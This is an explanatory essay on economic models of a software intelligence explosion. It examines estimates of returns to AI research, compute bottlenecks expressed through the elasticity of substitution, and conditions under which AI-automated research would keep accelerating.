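| Yearly improvement in software | r on staff | r on staff and compute | Return when only labour grows |
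|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

At tenfold improvement a year, the return on both inputs together is well above 1, but progress accelerates only if better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If it doesn't, software would have to improve more than 30-fold a year for the return on labour alone to exceed 1.

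The estimates differ so much partly because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. One method takes models that perform about equally well and measures how their training compute falls over time. Often only a handful of models are suitable, and the result can be absurd, such as a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. The other method fits a statistical model to performance, compute and release dates. One influential version assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

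#### Better data and larger training runs

A tenfold improvement every year would also mean that the language model DeepSeek-V3 used training compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models have fairly similar designs, so Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms can explain such a gain.

Better training data is one likely source of efficiency gains. Developers now filter their data carefully and generate much of it with other models. They also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which accounts for part of the apparent efficiency gain. AI companies also spend billions of dollars on data, much of it with outside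 suppliers. If the improvement from better data counts as software progress, the suppliers' work belongs in research input. Leaving it out makes r too high if it grew faster than the companies' own staff.

Some software improvements also become more valuable as training runs get larger. According to Epoch AI, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. At that rate, its advantage grows 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in training compute.

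If the pattern continued, the growth in the largest training runs, about 4.5-fold a year, would raise the Transformer's measured advantage 1.9-fold a year, or 0.63 log points, without any new ideas. Subtracting that from the 1.1 that Ho and Whitfill use would leave 0.47 for research and lower the return on staff from 1.3 to 0.55. The extrapolation is very uncertain, because the experiment's largest runs used about 10^18 operations and the paper extends its results to runs 100,000 times larger. Still, the calculation shows how training compute, which is not part of research effort, can inflate a return based on headcount.

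Epoch AI concludes that the higher estimates of software progress make an explosion more likely, but that the dependence of this progress on training compute makes one less likely. On balance, it considers an explosion less likely than before. But progress from better data may depend less on scale, and AI systems doing research might find improvements that people have missed.

#### Training and inference efficiency

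All these growth rates are for training, but the size of an AI workforce depends on inference. For image recognition, OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 16 months in training and every 15 months in inference. For language models, the less favourable rate in MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote implies that inference efficiency grows half as fast as training efficiency, measured in log points.

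Davidson and Houlden allow for this in a version of their estimate that counts only running costs. They lower the original 1.4 to about 1, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation and less precise arithmetic. They conclude that an r above 1 remains fairly likely. However, this version omits their main estimate's reductions for experimental compute and hardware scale. Including those two would lower the range to between 0.4 and 0.8, and gains in capability would have to make up the difference for r to exceed 1.

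### Who belongs in the count?

A headcount also requires deciding who counts as part of the field. Eth and Davidson think that hundreds of thousands of people worldwide may work on AI software, but that the vast majority are not trying to improve the most advanced systems. Miscounting by the same factor every year does not affect the estimate of r. As Chan and colleagues point out, the estimate is skewed when the number of people left out grew at a different rate from the number included.

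The count for computer vision shows how this can happen. It includes only authors whose papers OpenAlex also labels as deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Few people worked in this area in 2012, and the number of authors then grew by almost 90 percent (0.64 log points) a year. A count of everyone in computer vision would probably have grown more slowly. If that broader count had grown by 0.3 log points a year, the ratio of growth rates would be 3.1 instead of 1.45.

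A narrow count also misses researchers in neighbouring fields who contribute ideas. Language models rely on residual connections, which pass information around layers of a neural network and came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill considered adding vision researchers to the count for language models, but much vision research has nothing to do with language.

The figures for OpenAI have the same problem. Its staff build on research at universities and other companies, and the efficiency estimate covers the whole industry. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and compute grew more slowly in academia than at AI companies, so a broader measure of input would give a higher r. If outside researchers contribute half of the useful work and their number grows by 0.3 log points a year, total labour grows by about 0.58 instead of 0.85, and the return on headcount rises from 1.3 to 1.9.

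A forecaster who uses that higher return also has to keep the outside researchers in the forecast. In this example, half of the original work happened outside the company, so a 900-fold increase in the company's own cognitive labour raises the total only 450-fold. The difference matters little after such a large increase but a great deal early in automation, when doubling the company's research labour raises the total by only half.

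It is just as unclear which employees within a company to count. A count of all employees includes sales and product teams, and if these grew faster than research teams, the estimated growth in research labour is too high and the estimate of r too low. A count of authors gives someone who contributed to one paper the same weight as a full-time researcher. In a field that grows by 90 percent a year, nearly half of the people have joined within the past year, so average experience may well have fallen. If it has, adjusting headcount for experience would lower the growth of research input and raise the estimate of r.

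Since 2025, headcount has also left out a growing share of the cognitive labour. Chan and colleagues report that the share of approved code written by AI systems at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. That share does not measure how much the systems contributed to research, but any contribution adds to progress without adding to headcount. An r estimated from these years using staff numbers alone will therefore be too high, and combining it with a forecast that counts AI systems as researchers would count their work twice.

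## When computing power limits what more researchers can do

Ho and Whitfill's return of 0.32 on labour alone depends on the Cobb-Douglas assumption that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, equals 1. If σ is below 1, research with a fixed amount of computing power has a maximum speed, however many researchers are added. A laboratory could then have millions of AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas.

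### How the ceiling arises

The CES function from the first section is easier to handle here when written with ρ, where σ = 1/(1−ρ):

R = [γ K^ρ + (1−γ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Only the compute term remains, and research effort approaches

R_max = γ^(1/ρ) K

With equal weights, K = 1 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's research effort. With ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5), it is only twice today's effort. Tom Davidson calculates ceilings like these in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

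| ρ | σ | Maximum research effort, compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | no limit |

The ceiling also depends heavily on γ, which equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute at today's mix of inputs. OpenAI's budget suggests that γ is about two-thirds, while a survey in which AI researchers guessed the effect of losing most of their compute implies 0.37. With ρ = −0.2, the first estimate lowers the ceiling from 32 to 8, and the second raises it from 32 to 144.

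Research can approach its ceiling very slowly. With ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, the ceiling is 32 times today's level, and getting halfway there takes 14,000 times as much labour. With σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1), research is already at half its maximum today.

Davidson treats R as the speed of software progress, which amounts to setting λ to 1. If parallel research efforts partly duplicate each other, the maximum speed is lower. With λ = 0.6, a 32-fold rise in research effort speeds up progress only 8-fold.

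### Arguments for and against a low ceiling

Epoch AI has made the best-known case for a compute bottleneck. It argues that researchers have to run experiments because nobody can work out from theory alone which changes to an AI system will help. Careful planning gets more out of each experiment, but only up to a point. After that, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find while the supply of experiments stays the same.

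To judge how soon this would happen, Epoch AI looked at other parts of the economy, such as US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7. In a passage Davidson quotes, Epoch AI argues that an elasticity this low would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. It acknowledges that it knows of no good estimate for AI research. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for labour and capital range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

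Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. One is that estimates of σ tend to be higher when they cover longer periods. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has nothing for the extra workers to do, but over decades its owners can redesign production around them. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research within days or weeks.

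Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. A ceiling of 6 means that trillions of superintelligent researchers, given today's chips, could make software progress only six times as fast. But they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of code, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. After discussing these options with AI researchers, he considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This range rests more on his judgement of which ceilings are plausible than on evidence about σ, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

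Another argument is that the equation leaves out a laboratory's ability to choose among several routes to better AI, such as building better tools around existing models or collecting data from their use. With σ below 1, the equation makes research depend on its scarcest input, but if even one route needs little compute, the laboratory can switch to it.

Davidson's remaining doubt is whether typical estimates can be extrapolated. The ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold in the data behind them, whereas AI could raise it many thousandfold. This is a good reason to distrust a precise ceiling, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling is higher.

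Overall, Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. If software efficiency normally triples each year, that is ten and a half years of progress in one. A maximum speed of 6 times normal would rule this out, but 32 times normal would allow it if ideas did not get harder to find too quickly.

### Faster progress without continued acceleration

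With ρ between −0.2 and 0, Davidson expects compute to make little difference early in a software intelligence explosion and a large difference once labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He is comparing the speed of research at each level of labour. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends instead on labour's elasticity, and a shortage of compute lowers that much sooner. With equal weights and compute fixed at 1, it is

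labour's elasticity = 1 / (1 + L^(−ρ))

Progress accelerates only if the product of this elasticity and r, the return on total research input, exceeds 1. The table shows the results for ρ = −0.2.

| Cognitive labour | Research effort, Cobb-Douglas | Research effort, ρ = −0.2 | Labour's elasticity, ρ = −0.2 | r needed for acceleration, ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| × 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
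| × 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| × 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 0.09 | 11 |

Under Cobb-Douglas, the required return stays at 2. With ρ = −0.2, a laboratory that automates its research and gains 1,000 times as much cognitive labour needs a return of 5. At OpenAI, the return on staff and compute together was about 1 if software efficiency tripled each year and 2 if it rose tenfold. So even mild complementarity could prevent a software intelligence explosion while letting research become ten times as fast, as long as better software doesn't increase the supply of experiments.

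### The growth of compute since 2012

The history of AI research is hard to reconcile with a low σ if the second input is raw computing power. Critics of the bottleneck argument estimate that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012. Research labour at the frontier has grown by only three or four orders of magnitude. The 2025 essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* puts the growth in compute at more than seven orders of magnitude.

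Suppose that labour and compute each have an elasticity of 0.5 today and that ρ is −0.4, close to the manufacturing estimate. With 100 million times less compute and 1,000 times less labour in 2012, the CES function implies that labour's elasticity would have been 0.01 that year. Doubling the number of researchers would have raised research effort by less than 1 percent. With σ = 0.5, adding researchers would have had almost no effect. Yet AI companies and universities were hiring researchers at the time, and progress was rapid.

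Laboratory budgets also suggest that σ is above 1, because laboratories have spent a larger share of their budgets on compute as it has become far cheaper relative to researchers.

A defender of the bottleneck view can answer that researchers need experiments large enough to show what will work in the biggest models, rather than compute itself, and that those models have grown along with the supply of chips. If the number of such experiments has barely changed since 2012, the historical objection is much weaker. If useful labour has also grown only tenfold, after allowing for duplication and less experienced recruits, then with ρ = −0.4 the elasticity of research with respect to experiments would have risen from 0.28 in 2012 to 0.5 now, which is quite believable.

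### Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for both versions of the second input. Their model starts when an AI system can replace any human AI researcher. Cognitive labour is then the number of human researchers, H, plus the number of AI copies that inference compute can support:

L = H + A K_inf / c

As before, c is the compute that one copy needs at the start. With H and all computing hardware fixed, labour eventually grows in proportion to software efficiency, A, but experimental compute does not grow. The condition for an explosion then depends on σ.

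| Elasticity of substitution | Condition in Whitfill and Wu's notation | Equivalent condition |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | β < 0 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | r > 1/(1−γ) |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | r > 1 |

When σ is above 1, labour's elasticity rises towards 1 as labour grows. Compute matters less and less, which leaves the simple condition from the first section. When σ = 1, labour's elasticity stays at 1−γ, so the return has to be correspondingly higher.

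When σ is below 1, research effort levels off at its ceiling. Progress can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would also produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

These conditions describe what happens eventually, so forecasters should not expect an abrupt change at σ = 1. With σ = 0.99 and equal weights, labour's elasticity falls only from 0.50 to 0.48 when labour grows 1,000-fold, and the ceiling is around 10^30. Software would presumably reach its physical limits long before compute became a serious bottleneck.

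### Estimating σ from laboratories' choices

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek changed their mix of inputs as prices changed. If a laboratory minimises its costs,

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where K is experimental compute, H is staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. When wages double relative to the price of compute, a laboratory with σ = 2 quadruples its compute per employee, while one with σ = 0.5 raises it by only 41 percent. The equation leaves out AI labour because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems contributed no research before 2025.

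The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

In the second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the largest training runs:

E = x K_res / K_tra

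K_res is experimental compute and K_tra is training compute. The factor x is how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-scale run, x is 1,000. With this input, the estimate of σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

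#### Why changing the input reverses the result

The same budget can imply both answers. Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff and uses ten times as much compute for both experiments and training, while the price of compute halves relative to wages.

| Change | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity per employee | 5 times as much | half as many |
| Price relative to wages | half | 5 times as high |
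| Implied σ | ln 5 / ln 2 = 2.3 | ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 |

Each experiment needs ten times as much compute at half the price per unit, so it costs five times as much relative to wages. In both columns, spending on experiments rises 2.5-fold relative to spending on staff. When an input takes a larger share of the budget, the laboratory must be using it to replace the other input if it has become cheaper, or must be unable to replace it easily if it has become more expensive.

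#### The assumed ratio of research to training compute

The main weakness of the estimates is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on experimental compute for most companies and years. The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of near-frontier experiments in their data never changes.

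Both estimates are sensitive to this assumption. If experimental compute in the example had grown fourfold instead of tenfold, spending on it would have risen as fast as spending on staff, and the implied σ would be 1 with either input.

The assumption causes a further problem for the near-frontier estimate. The regression's dependent variable is experimental compute per employee, and one of its explanatory variables is training compute. But experimental compute in these data is set at a third of training compute. If a company's staff never changed, the two variables would move in exact proportion, so training compute would explain all of the variation and prices none, giving σ = 0 whatever the true value. Staff did grow, but compute grew much faster, so the assumption alone would produce an estimate close to zero.

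This also weakens an argument for preferring the near-frontier version. Whitfill and Wu note that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ. That would be a reasonable test with independent data, but with these data the estimate could change even if raw compute were the right input.

#### Other checks

The next table shows how the results change with different data or methods.

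| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 in the last row is below 1, which changes the condition for an explosion. Its standard error is 0.10, so it is also consistent with Cobb-Douglas.

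The estimate in that row accounts for software progress by assuming that software efficiency doubles every eight months, which makes each experiment cheaper. But more efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If the calculation adjusted the price but not the quantity, as its description suggests, its σ is too low. The first and last estimates together imply that compute per employee grew by about 1.42 log points a year and that wages relative to the price of compute grew by 0.55. Adding software progress of 1.04 log points a year to both gives a σ of 2.46/1.59, or about 1.5.

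Much of the other data is also rough. The staff numbers include people in sales and operations. Where companies' accounts did not give average pay, Whitfill and Wu estimated it from sources such as job postings and salary websites. They based the price of compute on cloud rental rates and guessed which chips each company used. Their figures for training compute cover only known models. Critics calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at about $30 million, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion. If the figures were all off by the same proportion, σ would not be affected, but there is little reason to expect the proportion to stay constant.

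Laboratories may also have bought more compute for reasons unrelated to its price, such as new investment or evidence that larger models were worth building. Using local wages addresses only part of this problem. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the evidence for a bottleneck in experiments was not overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A direct test would be to give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to measure σ, and Ho and Whitfill argue that the wider debate needs experiments too.

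### If better software makes experiments cheaper

In Whitfill and Wu's conditions, better software increases the number of AI researchers but not the number of experiments. Davidson objects, as he and Eth did earlier, that both should rise because more efficient training lets the same chips run more experiments.

If software multiplies both inputs by A, constant returns to scale let us take A outside the function:

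R = F(A K_res, A K_inf / c) = A × F(K_res, K_inf / c)

Everything inside the last bracket is fixed, so research effort grows in proportion to A whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion is again φ + λ > 1, or r > 1. Whether researchers can replace experiments no longer matters, because the laboratory gets more of both.

The two inputs can grow at different rates. Suppose the number of experiments grows as A^a and cognitive labour as A^b. In the long run, research effort grows at the slower of the two rates if σ is below 1, at the faster if σ is above 1, and at their weighted average if σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas). The table applies this to four cases, using equal weights where σ = 1.

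| Effect of better software | a | b | σ below 1 | σ = 1 | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More labour, no more experiments | 0 | 1 | no explosion unless β < 0 | r > 2 | r > 1 |
| Labour and experiments grow equally | 1 | 1 | r > 1 | r > 1 | r > 1 |
| Labour grows half as fast as experiments | 1 | 0.5 | r > 2 | r > 1.33 | r > 1 |
| Experiments grow half as fast as labour | 0.5 | 1 | r > 2 | r > 1.33 | r > 1 |

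The third row could apply to language models. Under the less favourable rate in MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote, efficiency in running models grows half as fast as efficiency in training them. Experiments are mostly training, so the AI workforce would then become the bottleneck.

#### Why the reply fails for near-frontier experiments

Suppose a laboratory can run 50 experiments a month, each with a hundredth of the compute of its largest training run. Its software then becomes twice as efficient. Each experiment can now test a more capable model, but the largest training run also produces one. If a useful experiment still needs a hundredth of the largest run's compute, the laboratory can still run only 50. In the formula for E, software efficiency multiplies both K_res and K_tra, so it cancels out, and the first row of the table applies again.

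In one intermediate case, making the largest model's effective compute 100 times larger requires experiments that are only ten times larger, so the number of possible experiments grows as the square root of A (the fourth row). An explosion is then possible even with σ below 1, but only if the return exceeds 2.

A laboratory could also stop making its largest models more capable for a while and use each gain in efficiency to train them with less compute, which would free chips for more experiments. In the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a defender of rapid acceleration suggests that AI researchers could aim for a training run of 10^25 operations. This might use a thousandth of the available training compute, and giving up the rest would set the laboratory back by the equivalent of just over four years of algorithmic progress. If research at the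 smaller scale were 100 times as fast, the laboratory would make up that progress in about two weeks.

This works only if small models are good enough to learn from. A critic in the same discussion doubts that researchers could have developed reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2, which were too weak to learn either. Another commenter points out that many ideas look promising in small tests but fail in larger ones, and guesses that developers usually confirm a new method within a factor of 100 of its final scale. But some inventions, including the Transformer, have remained useful as models grew enormously.

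Better extrapolation from small experiments would also help. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a constant x, however large, has no effect on the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept learning to draw the same conclusions from ever smaller experiments, x would keep rising, and the effective number of experiments would grow without more chips.

Davidson argues that the near-frontier version implies a slowdown in software progress that has not happened. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If these experiments were a true bottleneck, progress should have slowed. An individual laboratory may have kept its own number of these experiments steady by spending more. But even then, with σ close to zero, its research effort would have been flat for a decade while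 ideas got harder to find, so its progress should also have slowed. The steady pace of progress is therefore evidence against perfect complements, though not against a σ of 0.7.

### Kwa's case for Cobb-Douglas

Thomas Kwa avoids the CES form in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He was simplifying the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model with 33 parameters. Its median value of ρ for labour and compute is −0.15, and its plausible range includes zero. Kwa sets ρ to zero and writes software progress as

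dS/dt = (H / (1−f))^a C^ζ S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, H is human labour, C is compute and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents a and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. People concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half of the tasks doubles the human labour on each remaining one.

One of the AI Futures Model's developers objected that Cobb-Douglas would allow infinite progress if compute became infinite and labour stayed the same. Kwa finds that result less absurd than it sounds. He thinks developers with unlimited compute might need only days or weeks to reach superintelligence, and could then find algorithms that would otherwise take people billions of years.

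His second reply is that compute keeps growing in his forecast, so the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold. With equal weights and fixed compute, a tenfold rise in labour gives 9 percent less research effort at ρ = −0.15 than under Cobb-Douglas, and a 100-fold rise gives about a third less. Simplifying to Cobb-Douglas therefore makes little difference at the lower end of his range but a noticeable one at the upper end.

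This defence doesn't apply to a software intelligence explosion, where labour could grow far more than 100-fold with no new hardware. Kwa's model does not produce an explosion under those conditions. The fraction f rises along an S-shaped curve as software and compute improve, and a parameter v sets how fast it rises. With compute and human labour fixed, the growth rate of S can rise only if a × v is greater than β. In his parameter ranges, a × v is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so progress always slows.

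Kwa nevertheless predicts that AI will automate 99 percent of AI research by about 2032 and research output will be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. These predictions depend on growth in compute, which he assumes will be 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and slower afterwards.

### Faster and more capable researchers

The estimates of σ from factories and laboratories describe the effect of employing more people, but AI systems could also think faster than people or make better decisions. In a survey Davidson reports, eight AI researchers gave a median estimate that progress would speed up sixfold if every employee at an AI company were as good as its best one. A sixfold speed-up would already reach the maximum that unlimited labour could produce at ρ = −0.4. The estimates are only guesses, but if they are roughly right, either the maximum is higher or greater ability speeds up research in ways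 that extra staff cannot.

The CES function suggests that a researcher who writes code faster adds to L and remains subject to the ceiling, while one who chooses more informative experiments gets more out of each unit of compute. If better choices make every experiment q times as informative, qK replaces K in the equation, and the ceiling rises by a factor of q. A tenfold improvement would raise it from 6 to 60.

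*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* approaches the question by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing:

- SlowCorp has 800 researchers of typical ability and one week to work.
- NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers of mixed ability and a year.
- AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers, all as good as the world's best, and 50 years. These stand for AI systems that think 50 times as fast as people.

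The essay estimates that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. It argues that if losing labour slows research at least tenfold, gaining labour should speed research up by a similar factor, so AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times.

With σ below 1, however, gains and losses are not symmetrical. Measured as people multiplied by time, SlowCorp has 250 times less labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times more. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights at NormalCorp, SlowCorp accomplishes 57 times less than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp accomplishes only five times more. Someone who believes computing power is a bottleneck can therefore accept that SlowCorp would accomplish very little and still expect only modest gains from automation.

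The essay replies that this requires today's researchers to be at a special point, where less labour would be disastrous but more would hardly help. Beings who thought 50 times more slowly than we do could make the same argument about themselves, and they would be wrong. Laboratories pay heavily for both researchers and chips, which suggests that neither is yet the only bottleneck. But this is little evidence of what would happen with 2,500 times as much labour.

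One commenter objects that SlowCorp would do badly partly because nobody has developed research methods for a company with 625,000 chips per researcher. If SlowCorp had always had that many chips per researcher, it would have automated much of the experimentation and progressed faster. In that case, imagining SlowCorp with today's methods exaggerates the value of labour.

Waiting for results also limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. If each round of research takes one week of thinking and four weeks of computing, thinking 50 times as fast shortens the round from five weeks to just over four. The laboratory could finish each experiment sooner by using more chips for it, but it would then run fewer experiments at once.

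Better judgement about which experiments to run avoids this limit, but acquiring that judgement may also require compute. Another commenter argues that researchers acquire it mostly by seeing the results of experiments, and that spending longer on designing an experiment soon stops helping. If so, AI systems' judgement would improve only as fast as the chips produced new results. They could still start with an advantage over people, because one system can learn from every experiment a laboratory has recorded.

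## A cost-weighted index of laboratory inputs

Ho and Whitfill combined OpenAI's staff and computing power into one measure of research effort, but they left out AI agents, which did little research for most of the period they studied. Cunningham and colleagues include them in their measure, R, which combines human researchers (L), experimental compute (E) and the inference compute that runs AI researchers (K). They use R to test whether better AI models already speed up research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Their rough calculation suggests that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

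### Two ways to measure growth in research effort

A laboratory that knows how much of each input it uses can average the growth rates, weighted by their shares S of research spending:

g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

A laboratory that knows only what it spends can subtract the growth in input prices, where p is the growth in each input's price:

g_R = g_spending − (S_L p_L + S_E p_E + S_K p_K)

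The two results are identical. Spending on an input is its price times its quantity, so in log points the growth rates of price and quantity add up to the growth in spending.

Bloom and colleagues' wage deflator works poorly for AI laboratories because they spend much of their research money on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a laboratory's research budget triples in a year, wages rise by 10 percent, consumer prices rise by 3 percent and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power. The laboratory spends a third of the budget on staff and the rest on computing power. The table shows the growth in research effort under three deflators, and the return to research if software efficiency also tripled.

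| Deflator | Change in prices, log points | Growth in research effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's wage | +0.10 | 2.7-fold | 1.10 |
| Consumer prices | +0.03 | 2.9-fold | 1.03 |
| Share-weighted input prices | −0.17 | 3.5-fold | 0.87 |

The wage deflator misses about a fifth of the growth in research effort, measured in log points, and raises r by about a quarter.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index fits AI research, because compute prices fall quickly and wages do not. An index of wages or of computer prices covers only part of the budget, and an index that gives the two fixed weights becomes inaccurate when laboratories shift spending from salaries to chips.

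The unit of inference is also unclear. The 1.35-fold improvement is in the price of a computing operation, but the price of running an open-weight model of a given ability fell 4.6-fold a year in Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues' data on science questions. If inference takes 10 percent of the budget, falling prices add 0.03 log points a year to research effort when the unit is an operation, and 0.15 when it is a question answered equally well. In Cunningham and colleagues' main model, K is raw computing power, and better AI models enter separately through their capabilities. A forecaster who deflates inference spending by the price of a given ability and then adds the effect of better AI models counts much of the improvement twice.

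### A condition with three terms

With staff and computing power fixed, progress can keep accelerating only through a loop in which better software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort improves the software. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress accelerates if

r × ε_RC × ε_CA > 1

Here r is the return to research. ε_RC is the percentage rise in research effort when AI capabilities rise by 1 percent, and ε_CA is the percentage rise in capabilities when software efficiency rises by 1 percent.

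The condition follows from the growth-rate equation, g_A = θ R^λ A^(−β). If a 1 percent improvement in software raises research effort by ε_RC × ε_CA percent, then

g_A is proportional to A^(λ ε_RC ε_CA − β)

Growth speeds up when the exponent is positive, and dividing this inequality by β gives the condition for acceleration. Eth and Davidson's threshold of r > 1 is the special case where research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, so ε_RC × ε_CA = 1.

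### The 15 percent threshold

To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year. They also assume that staff and experimental compute each triple yearly, because staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year. Since both inputs grow at the same rate, the budget split between them does not affect r, which is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. They ignore inference compute because it probably took a small share of spending in the years their estimate of software progress covers.

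They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points for each log point of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute. They also define C as the exponential of the score, so that one index point is one log point of capabilities and ε_CA is 6.5. This scale is a convention, and another scale would change ε_RC and ε_CA but not their product.

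They had almost no evidence on ε_RC, so they calculated how large it would have to be:

1 × ε_RC × 6.5 > 1, or ε_RC > 0.154

To meet the condition, a model that scores one point higher would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

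The threshold is easier to understand over a full doubling of software efficiency, which adds 4.5 index points. With r = 1, research effort must also double to keep progress from slowing as ideas get harder to find. A doubling is 0.69 log points, so research effort must grow by 0.154 log points per index point.

In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. The rate of software progress makes a particularly large difference. The table keeps growth in research effort at threefold a year.

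| Yearly improvement in software | r | Required response per index point, log points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.13 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.07 |

All four rates come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The highest is the best guess from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

#### Is 6.5 the right value?

The slope of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Models with more compute tend to be newer and have better software, so a regression on compute alone includes the effect of better software in the slope. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, software efficiency grew threefold, and the two were perfectly correlated across models, the true slope would be 3.8 and the threshold 27 percent. This is the extreme case, since models released in the same year also differ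 in compute.

Better software may also be a poor substitute for compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative, based on evidence that some algorithms help mostly in large training runs, in which capabilities equal min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. Better software then helps only until A reaches T. If a laboratory stops adding training compute, its capabilities therefore cannot rise above T², and ε_CA eventually falls to zero.

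However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If the supply of chips were fixed, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make small runs more useful, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A slope estimated while compute was growing may therefore be a poor guide to progress without new chips.

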